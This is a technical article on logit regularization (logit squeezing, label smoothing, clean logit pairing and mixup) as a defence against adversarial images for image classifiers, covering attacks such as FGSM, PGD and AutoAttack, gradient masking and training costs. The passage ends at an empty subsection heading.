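# Logit regularization as a defence against adversarial images, and how it combines with other defences

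## Adversarial images, output scores and the measurement of robustness

Logit regularization is a family of training methods that keep an image classifier's raw output scores, its logits, small or close together, either by penalizing the scores or by softening the training labels. Researchers took it up around 2018 as a defence against adversarial images, which are pictures that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a classifier gets wrong. The method appealed to them because it needs little extra computation. Adversarial training, one of the few defences to survive strong attacks, multiplies the computation needed for training several times, whereas a penalty on the logits adds almost none because the network already calculates them.

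It is hard to establish whether logit regularization works, because a classifier's measured robustness depends on how hard somebody tried to break it. This section describes the output scores first, then the attacks.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one logit for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. This loss is near zero when the correct class gets nearly all the probability.

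A classifier with three classes (cat, dog, truck) might assign a picture of a cat logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the loss is 0.143. The logit gap between cat and dog, meaning the true class's logit minus the rival's, is 2. The prediction changes once the gap between cat and either other class falls below zero.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that cross-entropy stays the same if every logit shifts by the same amount, but changes if all the logits are multiplied by a common factor. Adding 10 to all three scores in the example leaves the loss unchanged. Doubling them to 8, 4 and 0 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.982 and cuts the loss to 0.018, even though a network with doubled logits gives every image the same label as before.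 Training can therefore lower the loss on images the network already gets right just by inflating the scores, which logit regularization discourages.

### What counts as an adversarial image

An adversarial image is a valid image $x'$ that lies within a distance ε of a correctly classified image $x$ but that the classifier labels differently. The usual distance for images is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains this limit as allowing the attacker to change every pixel by up to ε. A common value for ε, the perturbation budget, is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, when pixels run from 0 to 1. Both scales are in use, so a budget is hard to interpret unless its scale is given.

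*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that a linear score is enough to explain why so small a change matters. If the score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With an illustrative average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96, nearly half the gap between the cat and dog scores above.

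The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In most work on logit penalties, the attacker wants any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the defended model's weights and computes the perturbation on that model. Carlini and colleagues treat this as the proper default because, as cryptographers argue, a defence should not depend on its design staying secret. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and reuses it against the defended one.

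Carlini and colleagues also concede that the set-up is narrow, since real attackers need not limit how much they change each pixel. They justify it by arguing that a classifier that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

Nearly all the evidence comes from five image datasets. The perturbation budgets below are from Croce and Hein's evaluations, except the one for SVHN, which is from *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019), a paper that argues for logit penalties as a defence.

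| Dataset | Contents | Budget on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, ten classes | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size and number, in 100 classes | 8/255 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers, 604,388 for training | 12/255 |
| ImageNet | Large photographs in 1,000 classes | 4/255 |

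The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

### How attackers search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest attack:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the network's weights. The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, and the attack moves every pixel by the full budget at once. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one undefended network on 89.4% of test images.

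One large step can overshoot when the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The projection Π clips any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the search starts from a random point inside the budget. With random restarts, the attacker repeats the search from new starting points and keeps the most harmful result.

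Measured robust accuracy, the share of images a network labels correctly under attack, depends on how much effort goes into the attack. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images it labels correctly) of 87.3%. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. On MNIST, another network's robust accuracy was 93.2% with forty steps of PGD from one starting point, and 90.4% when the same attack used twenty starting points.

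Some attacks do without the network's gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted an older optimization method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), for the purpose. The attacker draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the network a short distance $c$ to either side of the current image, and estimates the gradient from the difference:

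$$g = \frac{f(x+cv)-f(x-cv)}{2c}\,v$$

The function $f$ is the gap between the true class's logit and the largest logit among the other classes. The attacker averages over many random vectors to get a direction, then steps against it to shrink the gap. Summers and Dinneen ran SPSA on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images because the full test set would have taken them roughly 90 hours.

Transfer attacks are easier to run than direct attacks but usually weaker, so accuracy under transfer attacks alone is weak evidence that a defence is robust. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD images computed on an independently trained copy, it kept 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when they attacked it directly. With images from a copy trained only on natural images, it kept 86.0%, almost its accuracy on clean images.

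All these methods have settings, and a poor choice of step size can make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, removes the choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls; another searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

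$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest. For the cat picture, the loss is −0.5. Doubling the logits leaves it unchanged but reduces cross-entropy by a factor of nearly eight. An attack that does not depend on the scale of the logits is a particularly useful check on a defence whose whole effect is on the logits. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine rival classes in turn.

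### Adversarial training and its cost

If attacks find the images that a classifier gets wrong, the obvious remedy is to train on those images. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches within the budget for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Because the weights change at every update, adversarial images made for earlier weights become outdated, and the trainer has to generate new ones.

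Adversarial training with N-step PGD takes about N+1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. One more forward and backward pass then updates the weights, and ordinary training needs only this last pair. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with seven-step PGD. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from zero to 45.84%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.01% to 87.25%. They also note that, for ImageNet, one earlier group had used 128 high-end graphics processors and another had used 53.

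Adversarial training can also be made faster without logit penalties. Shafahi and colleagues' own "free" method takes the gradient for the image from the same backward pass that updates the weights, and replays each batch of images several times so that the perturbation can build up. It matched seven-step PGD training in about 785 minutes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) objected that this was still slow, at over ten hours for CIFAR-10 when ordinary training can finish in minutes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the free method, with the same min-max objective. A defence intended to reduce training time therefore has to beat the faster forms of adversarial training as well as the slower ones.

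### Upper bounds, lower bounds and masked gradients

Suppose an attack fails on 60% of the test images. Some of those images have no adversarial version within the budget, while others have one that the attack missed. The 60% is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between measured and true robustness "obscurity". The measured robustness of one published CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to below 10% when they attacked it with SPSA, and that of an ImageNet defence fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training stayed at about 47%.

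A certified method proves, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented, as the survey *SoK* (2020) explains. This bound can be close to the upper bound obtained from attacks. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, the certified figure was 93.32% and the AutoAttack figure 93.96%, a gap of 0.64 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with large budgets, certified methods could not compete with adversarial training at the time. Summers and Dinneen report only results under attack for their logit penalties, without certificates, so their evidence of robustness depends on how strong the attacks were.

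The most common way for an attack to be bad is gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when its loss surface gives a gradient attack nothing useful to follow, although adversarial images are still there. Croce and Hein give a case that turns on logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

When the logits are so large that $p_y$ is practically 1, every term of the gradient is close to zero, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved version of PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD far more effective. Overly large logits hindered the attack in this case, but a penalty that shrinks logits can also hinder an attack in other ways.

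Gradient masking was widespread when logit penalties appeared. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all described as robust to white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masking. It also listed signs of masking, such as FGSM doing better than PGD, or a gradient-free attack doing better than a gradient-based one. Without masking, random sampling inside the budget should not find adversarial images that PGD missed. A larger budget should help the attacker, and an unlimited one should reduce accuracy to zero. SPSA is useful mainly as a test for masking. It does worse than PGD on an adversarially trained network, so where it does better, the gradients are probably masked.

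AutoAttack has since become the standard test. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 defended models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, in case new defences come to fit AutoAttack too closely. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that, at 8/255, AutoAttack alters images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair point about deployed systems, but it matters less for comparing classifiers, and an attacker who knew of the detector would try to evade it as well.

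### The claim about logit penalties

Summers and Dinneen argue that logit regularization makes a classifier more robust and can be combined with other defences "at little to no marginal cost". The claim of low overhead is easy to accept, since a penalty on the logits needs no extra attack steps and softened labels only require changing the targets before training starts. Shafahi and colleagues likewise list such methods among those that can run alongside adversarial training, but add that nobody had yet tried them at the scale of ImageNet.

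How much robustness logit regularization provides is contested. In one of Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained only on clean images, with softened labels, kept 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 46.1% for their adversarially trained network. Ten-step PGD is a weak attack, and 41.7% is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. If the result held under stronger attacks, softened labels would provide most of the benefit of adversarial training in a small fraction of the computing time. Combining logit regularization with adversarial training needs a separate test, because the penalty may add no robustness beyond what adversarial training already provides, even if using both takes no extra computation.

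## What each penalty does to the output scores

Plain cross-entropy has no point at which the logits are large enough. Take a classifier with $C$ classes and an image whose rival logits are all equal. The loss then depends only on the logit gap $g$:

$$L(g)=\ln\big(1+(C-1)e^{-g}\big)$$

With ten classes, the cross-entropy loss is 0.059 when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by 5, 0.0004 when the gap is 10, and about 0.00000002 when it is 20. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class, so the pressure to widen the gap weakens as $p$ approaches 1 but never reverses. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) prove in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that no finite set of logits minimizes this loss. In practice, logits stay finite because training ends after a set number of steps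 and usually also penalizes large weights.

Logit squeezing, label smoothing and clean logit pairing each add a pressure in the opposite direction, and the two pressures balance at some gap. The balance points below assume that the network can produce any logits for each training image. Kanai and colleagues make the same assumption and admit that it is strong.

### Logit squeezing

Logit squeezing penalizes the size of the logit vector $z$. Kanai and colleagues write the loss for one image as

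$$L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|_2^2$$

where $\|z\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared logits and λ sets the strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best logits:

$$z_y=\frac{1-p_y}{\lambda},\qquad z_i=-\frac{p_i}{\lambda}\quad(i\neq y)$$

The true class gets a positive logit, the rivals get negative ones, and together they sum to zero.

As an example, take ten classes and a penalty of $0.05\|z\|^2$, so that λ is 0.1, and let the nine rivals share the remaining probability equally. Subtracting a rival's logit from the true one gives

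$$g=\frac{1-p}{0.1}\Big(1+\frac19\Big)\approx 11.1\,(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+9e^{-g}}$$

These equations have no neat solution, but trial and error works. A gap of 3 makes the right-hand side 3.44, so 3 is too small, and a gap of 3.3 makes it 2.77, so 3.3 is too large. The two sides are equal at a gap of about 3.1. The true class then has a logit of 2.82 and each rival has a logit of −0.31, so a network that reached this optimum would label every training image correctly but give the true class a probability of only 0.72.

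A penalty fifty times weaker, $0.001\|z\|^2$, allows a gap of 6.6 and a probability of 0.99. Summers and Dinneen used coefficients of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, 0.0001 on SVHN and 0.00003 on CIFAR-100, always together with adversarial training and smoothed labels. At these strengths, squeezing alone would restrict the logits mildly.

The other common form, which looks similar but behaves differently, comes from *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019), a separate paper from the one on free adversarial training. It stacks the logits of a batch of images into a matrix $Z$ and adds $\beta\|Z\|_F$ to the loss. The Frobenius norm $\|Z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the penalty leaves it unsquared. The paper's values of β run from 0.5 to 10, thousands of times larger than Summers and Dinneen's coefficients.

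No fixed factor converts the squared penalty's coefficient into the batch penalty's β. The squared penalty's gradient on a logit is proportional to that logit, so it grows as the logits grow. The batch penalty's gradient is $\beta z/\|Z\|_F$, which stays the same if every logit in the batch doubles. It also depends on the batch size. If the loss sums the cross-entropy over a batch of 128 images, a β of about 3.4 gives the same best gap as $0.05\|z\|^2$. With a batch of 32, the equivalent β is about 1.7.

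The batch penalty can also reduce all the logits to zero, because it pulls them towards zero with full strength β however small they are. The squared penalty's pull fades as the logits approach zero, so some gap between them always remains. For ten classes and a batch of 128 images, cross-entropy cannot overcome the batch penalty once β exceeds about 10.7, and the best logits are then all zero. At a β of 10, the best gap is only 0.55.

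Shafahi and colleagues found that training often failed when β was large. In one set of MNIST runs, with random noise added to the images, clean accuracy was 99.18% at a β of 5 and 12.93% at a β of 10, little better than guessing. The threshold could plausibly explain that collapse, since it is lower for smaller batches. It does not explain another run, without noise, in which clean accuracy was 64.14% at a β of only 2.

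### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target and leaves the rest of the loss alone. Ordinary training aims at a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the version that Summers and Dinneen use, the targets with smoothing strength $s$ are

$$q_y=1-s,\qquad q_i=\frac{s}{C-1}\quad(i\neq y)$$

The cross-entropy against these targets, $-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i$, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the targets. Because softmax makes the difference between two logits equal to the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, the best gap follows directly:

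$$g^*=\ln q_y-\ln q_i=\ln\frac{(1-s)(C-1)}{s}$$

For ten classes, the best gap is $\ln 81 = 4.39$ at $s = 0.1$ and $\ln 3 = 1.10$ at $s = 0.75$. Widening the gap beyond this raises the loss. At $s = 0.1$, the loss rises from 0.54 at the best gap to 2.0 at a gap of 20, where plain cross-entropy is practically zero.

Softening the labels is mathematically the same as adding a penalty on the logits. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, show that the smoothed loss equals

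$$L+s\Big(z_y-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\neq y}z_i\Big)$$

The bracket is the true logit minus the average of the other logits. This penalty shrinks that gap with constant strength $s$, whereas squared squeezing pulls harder as the logits grow. Plain cross-entropy widens the gap with strength $1-p$, so it balances this penalty when $1-p=s$. That gives $p=1-s$, which matches the target.

The best gap also depends on the number of classes. At $s = 0.1$, it is 4.39 for ten classes, 6.79 for 100 and 9.10 for 1,000, so the same setting limits the gap less on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

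A second convention makes published strengths harder to compare. Shafahi and colleagues mix the original label with a uniform distribution over all the classes, including the true one, so the true class gets back part of the probability it loses. Their strength α corresponds to $s=\alpha(1-1/C)$. With ten classes, an α of 0.75 gives a best gap of 1.47, compared with 1.10 for an $s$ of 0.75. Their strongest setting, an α of 0.95, gives 0.42. In the convention of Summers and Dinneen, 0.95 would not be a valid strength for ten classes, because every class already has the same target at 0.9.

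Measured logits come close to these predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its logits on the original test images. Without smoothing, the logits covered a range of about 20. With $s = 0.75$, the range was about 1.2, slightly more than the predicted gap of 1.10. A small excess is expected because the range covers the logits of many images and no network fits its targets perfectly. The smoothed network's logits also fell much more clearly into two groups, as they should if the best logit for the true class differs from a single best value for all the other classes. Summers and Dinneen report, without giving figures, that they saw the same behaviour at every positive strength and that it became more pronounced as $s$ increased.

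*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses this grouping more generally, in linear classifiers with any convex penalty on the logits, including label smoothing. The penalty sets a finite target for each training example's logits, and training gathers the logits around it as tightly as the data allow. In simulations, the logits of test examples also gathered around the target, but more loosely.

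In simulations by Beck and colleagues, even a weak penalty abruptly changed the direction of the classifier's weight vector, which moved the boundary between the classes. Strengthening the penalty further mostly changed the vector's length. At least in the linear case, then, training with a penalty produces a different classifier rather than just rescaling the scores, which would leave every prediction unchanged. Their proofs do not extend to deep networks trained end to end.

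#### Label smoothing as a substitute for distillation

Label smoothing began as a way to stop classifiers becoming overconfident and to improve their accuracy on new images. Its use as a defence dates to 2016, when Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, according to Shafahi and colleagues, wanted a replacement for defensive distillation that took less computation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defender trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second network with the first one's output probabilities as its labels.

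Label smoothing computes soft labels from a formula, so it does not need the first network that defensive distillation trains to produce them. However, it loses information about individual images because it gives every cat the same label, whereas distillation can give a dog-like cat a higher probability of "dog" than another cat. Goibert and Dohmatob note that a later attack broke defensive distillation, so label smoothing's similarity to it is not evidence that label smoothing works as a defence.

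Goibert and Dohmatob also tried other ways of sharing out the probability taken from the true class:

- Adversarial label smoothing gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit, which penalizes the widest gap. Despite the name, it uses no adversarial images.
- Second-best label smoothing gives all of it to the strongest rival. At a strength of 0.1, the best gap to that rival is 2.20, but the other classes keep a target of zero, so nothing stops training from lowering their logits indefinitely.
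- Boltzmann label smoothing favours low-scoring classes to an adjustable degree, and ranges from the adversarial version to the standard one.

### Clean logit pairing

Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between images. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, split each batch of $m$ unperturbed images into two halves, match each image in one half with an image in the other, and add

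$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|z^{(i)}-z^{(i+m/2)}\big\|^2$$

to the loss, taking the squared distance as the measure of difference. The pairs are random. With ten equally common classes, nine pairs in ten contain images of different classes, whose logits ought to differ. It is not obvious why anyone would want to make them alike.

A short calculation makes the effect clearer. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the logit vectors of two images drawn independently, and let μ be the average logit vector over all images. Then

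$$\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|z'\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}[z]\cdot\mathbb{E}[z']=2\big(\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2-\|\mu\|^2\big)$$

The last bracket is the total variance, which is the variance of each class's logit, summed over the classes. Clean logit pairing therefore penalizes how far the logits spread around their average $\mu$, but not $\mu$ itself. Squared squeezing penalizes $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$, which is the total variance plus $\|\mu\|^2$.

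The difference matters when some classes are more common than others. In SVHN, the most common digit appears about three times as often as the rarest. Under clean logit pairing, a network can raise the common digit's logit by the same amount for every image without increasing the penalty, while squeezing penalizes that shift. When the classes are balanced and the incorrect classes are alike, the average logit vector has equal entries and does not help classification. Pairing with a coefficient of λ then has the same best gap as squeezing with $2\lambda\|z\|^2$, so a pairing coefficient of 0.025 gives the same gap of 3.1 as the example above.

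Label smoothing constrains the logits even less. Kannan and colleagues point out that it permits very large logits as long as the resulting probabilities are smooth. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes neither the smoothed loss nor plain cross-entropy. Squeezing penalizes such a shift, and so does pairing unless every other image's logits shift by the same amount.

The following table gives the best gaps for ten balanced classes under the same idealized assumptions.

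| Method | Setting | Best logit gap | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | None | Unlimited | Approaches 1 |
| Squared squeezing | $0.001\|z\|^2$ | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| Squared squeezing | $0.05\|z\|^2$ | 3.1 | 0.72 |
| Batch squeezing, 128 images | β = 5 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| Batch squeezing, 128 images | β = 10 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Label smoothing | s = 0.1 | 4.39 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | s = 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
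| Clean logit pairing | λ = 0.025 | 3.1 | 0.72 |

Squeezing came out of the pairing experiments. Kannan and colleagues were mainly interested in adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. They included random clean pairs as a control, to measure how much pairing helped without adversarial images. The control did better than they expected. They guessed that it made the network produce smaller logits, and tested this by penalizing the norm of the logits directly. The variance calculation supports their guess, since clean pairing amounts to squeezing the logits after subtracting their average.

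### Mixup

Mixup reaches the labels by way of the images. The trainer blends two training images pixel by pixel, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x}=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2,\qquad \tilde{q}=w\,q_1+(1-w)\,q_2$$

In mixup, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". Summers and Dinneen count mixup as logit regularization because its targets are soft, and add that it encourages the network to behave linearly between training images.

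Mixup limits the logits much less than label smoothing does. For the blended picture, the best gap between cat and truck is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The target for "dog" is still zero, so the best gap between cat and dog is unlimited. The limit between cat and truck also disappears as $w$ approaches 1 and the picture becomes an ordinary cat. Mixup sets no fixed target gap for an unmixed image, so any shrinking of the logits on those images must carry over from training on the blends.

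### What the penalties cost

A batch of 128 images with ten classes has 1,280 logits. Squared squeezing squares each logit and adds the square to a running total. On the backward pass, it multiplies each logit by the coefficient and adds the result to the existing gradient. That makes four operations per logit, or 5,120 per batch. Clean logit pairing has 64 pairs and therefore 640 differences, at about six operations each, or 3,840 per batch. Label smoothing adds almost no operations. Mixup needs about three operations per pixel value, or roughly 9,200 for each small colour image.

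The network itself requires far more computation than squeezing. One narrow convolutional layer, which slides 3-by-3 filters over a 32-by-32 image with 16 channels going in and 16 coming out, performs about 2.4 million multiplications per image and 302 million per batch. This is some 59,000 times the operation count for squeezing. An 18-layer network has more than a dozen convolutional layers and has to run backwards as well as forwards. Even with 1,000 classes, squeezing takes only 4,000 operations per image.

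Kannan and colleagues also note that the computation needed for clean logit pairing grows with the number of classes, but does not depend on the size of the network's hidden layers or the images, or on the number of attack steps. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that 80,000 updates of adversarial training with seven-step PGD take as long as 640,000 updates with label smoothing or squeezing.

Regularization can save less computation over a whole training run than it does per update, because regularized networks may need more updates. Shafahi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 80,000 to 320,000 updates, using between an eighth and a half of the computation of the adversarial training they compared against. They trained one of their MNIST networks for two million updates. On CIFAR-100, their longer squeezing run took 28.8 hours, only 16% less than the 34.3 hours for adversarial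 training with a two-step attack.

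## Why smaller scores could make a classifier harder to fool

An attacker changes a classifier's prediction by closing the logit gap between the true class and a rival. A penalty that narrows this gap in advance could still make the classifier harder to fool, because the perturbation an attacker needs also depends on how fast the gap closes as the pixels change. Shafahi and colleagues estimate the perturbation from these two quantities in their paper on label smoothing and logit squeezing. By their estimate, the attacker needs a larger perturbation if the penalty slows the closing by a larger factor than it narrows the gap.

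### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

Take an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, with logits $z_y$ for the true class and $z_r$ for a rival. If the attacker adds a small perturbation δ, each logit changes by roughly δ times its gradient, and the gap becomes

$$(z_y-z_r)+\delta^\top(\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_r)$$

The attacker wants this to be negative without moving any pixel by more than ε. As with any linear score, the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full ε, here against the sign of its entry in the gradient difference. The gap then falls by ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values. That sum is the L1 norm of the gradient difference, or the gradient gap. The label changes once ε exceeds

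$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_r}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_r\|_1}$$

With several rivals, the attacker picks the one with the smallest ratio, which need not be the one with the highest logit.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and a logit gap of 0.5. The true logit has gradient (5, 1) and the rival's has gradient (2, 3). The difference is (3, −2), so the gradient gap is 5 and the label changes at a perturbation of 0.1. There are three ways to raise that figure:

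- Widen the logit gap. A gap of 1 raises the smallest perturbation to 0.2.
- Shrink the gradients. Halving both of them, with the logit gap still at 0.5, also gives 0.2.
- Align the gradients. If the rival's gradient were (4, 1), its entries would still sum to 5, but the difference would be only (1, 0) and the smallest perturbation 0.5. Changes that lower the true logit would then lower the rival's logit nearly as much.

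### Why rescaling the logits does not help

A network can halve all its logits just by halving the weights and biases of its final layer. This also halves the gradients, which are derivatives of the logits, so the ratio stays the same. The following figures use pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Logit gap | Gradient gap | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
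| Original with all logits halved | 5 | 500 | 0.010 |
| Gradients reduced more than the gap | 4 | 100 | 0.040 |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, an attacker would fool both the original classifier and the version with halved logits. The classifier with a logit gap of 4 would withstand the attack, even though its gap is the smallest.

The argument about rescaling holds without the linear approximation, because rescaling leaves every label unchanged. Every adversarial image for the original network therefore also fools the rescaled one. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits also leaves its label unchanged, so removing the shared shifts that logit squeezing penalizes cannot by itself make a network more robust.

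A logit penalty therefore helps only if it shrinks the gradient gap by a larger factor than the logit gap. For example, raising the label smoothing strength from 0.1 to 0.75 with ten classes cuts the logit gap that minimizes the loss from 4.39 to 1.10. The gradient gap would have to shrink more than fourfold for the smoothed network to become more robust. None of the penalties contains a gradient, so their formulas don't guarantee this.

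There is still some reason to expect label smoothing to make a classifier harder to fool. It gives every cat image the same target logits, and a network that produces nearly the same logits for all cat images must have small gradients in the directions in which those images differ. However, an adversarial perturbation can move an image in directions in which natural images hardly vary, and training on natural images constrains the gradients in those directions much less.

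### How well the estimate predicts measured accuracy

Shafahi and colleagues tested the estimate by comparing the share of test images whose $\varepsilon_L$ exceeded the budget with the network's measured accuracy under one-step attacks. The attacks were FGSM on the cross-entropy loss and a version that follows the gradient of a loss on the logits.

| Network | Predicted accuracy | FGSM on cross-entropy | FGSM on logits |
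|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the prediction is within 1.3 percentage points of both measurements, which is good agreement for a formula that uses only the logits and gradients at the unperturbed image. But this compares only totals, so the estimate could still be wrong about many individual images if its errors in the two directions cancelled out.

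The attack used in this comparison was also weak. The same CIFAR-10 network kept only 45.84% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, so the estimate overstates its robustness by at least nine points. PGD can exploit curvature in the loss surface, but a linear formula ignores it. For the same reason, a network whose logits are flat at the clean image and steep a short distance away would get a high $\varepsilon_L$ without being robust.

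On MNIST, the estimate errs in the other direction, by 38.5 points. Shafahi and colleagues still call it a good ballpark figure, which is too generous for an error that large. They attribute the better result on CIFAR-10 to its smaller perturbations. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times as large, and a gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour that far away. The limits of the pixel scale may also contribute, since a fully black or white pixel can change in only one direction, but the formula lets every pixel change in whichever direction helps the attacker.

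The estimate is therefore more useful for explaining what a training method does to a network than for measuring how robust the network is.

### What adversarial training does to the logits

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which on its own would give the attacker less far to go. But the gradient gap shrinks much more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rises. On MNIST, the gradients of different logits also become slightly better aligned.

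The gap between logits narrows because smaller gaps give a lower loss on adversarial images. A network makes more mistakes on these images than on clean ones, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The individual logits also shrink, more so when the attack used in training is stronger, but this shrinkage accounts for only part of the narrowing.

Because the two gaps fell together, Shafahi and colleagues suspected that they were linked, and that narrowing the logit gap directly would also reduce the gradients. Their own test of label smoothing on MNIST did not support this. With α at 0.75, the gradient gap and the logit gap both shrank, the latter sharply, but the network became very slightly less robust. Without noise added to the training images, accuracy under forty-step PGD was zero at all three smoothing strengths they tried. Adding noise changed the result considerably,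 but that result reflects the combined effect of the noise and the penalty.

#### Small gaps between networks, large gaps within them

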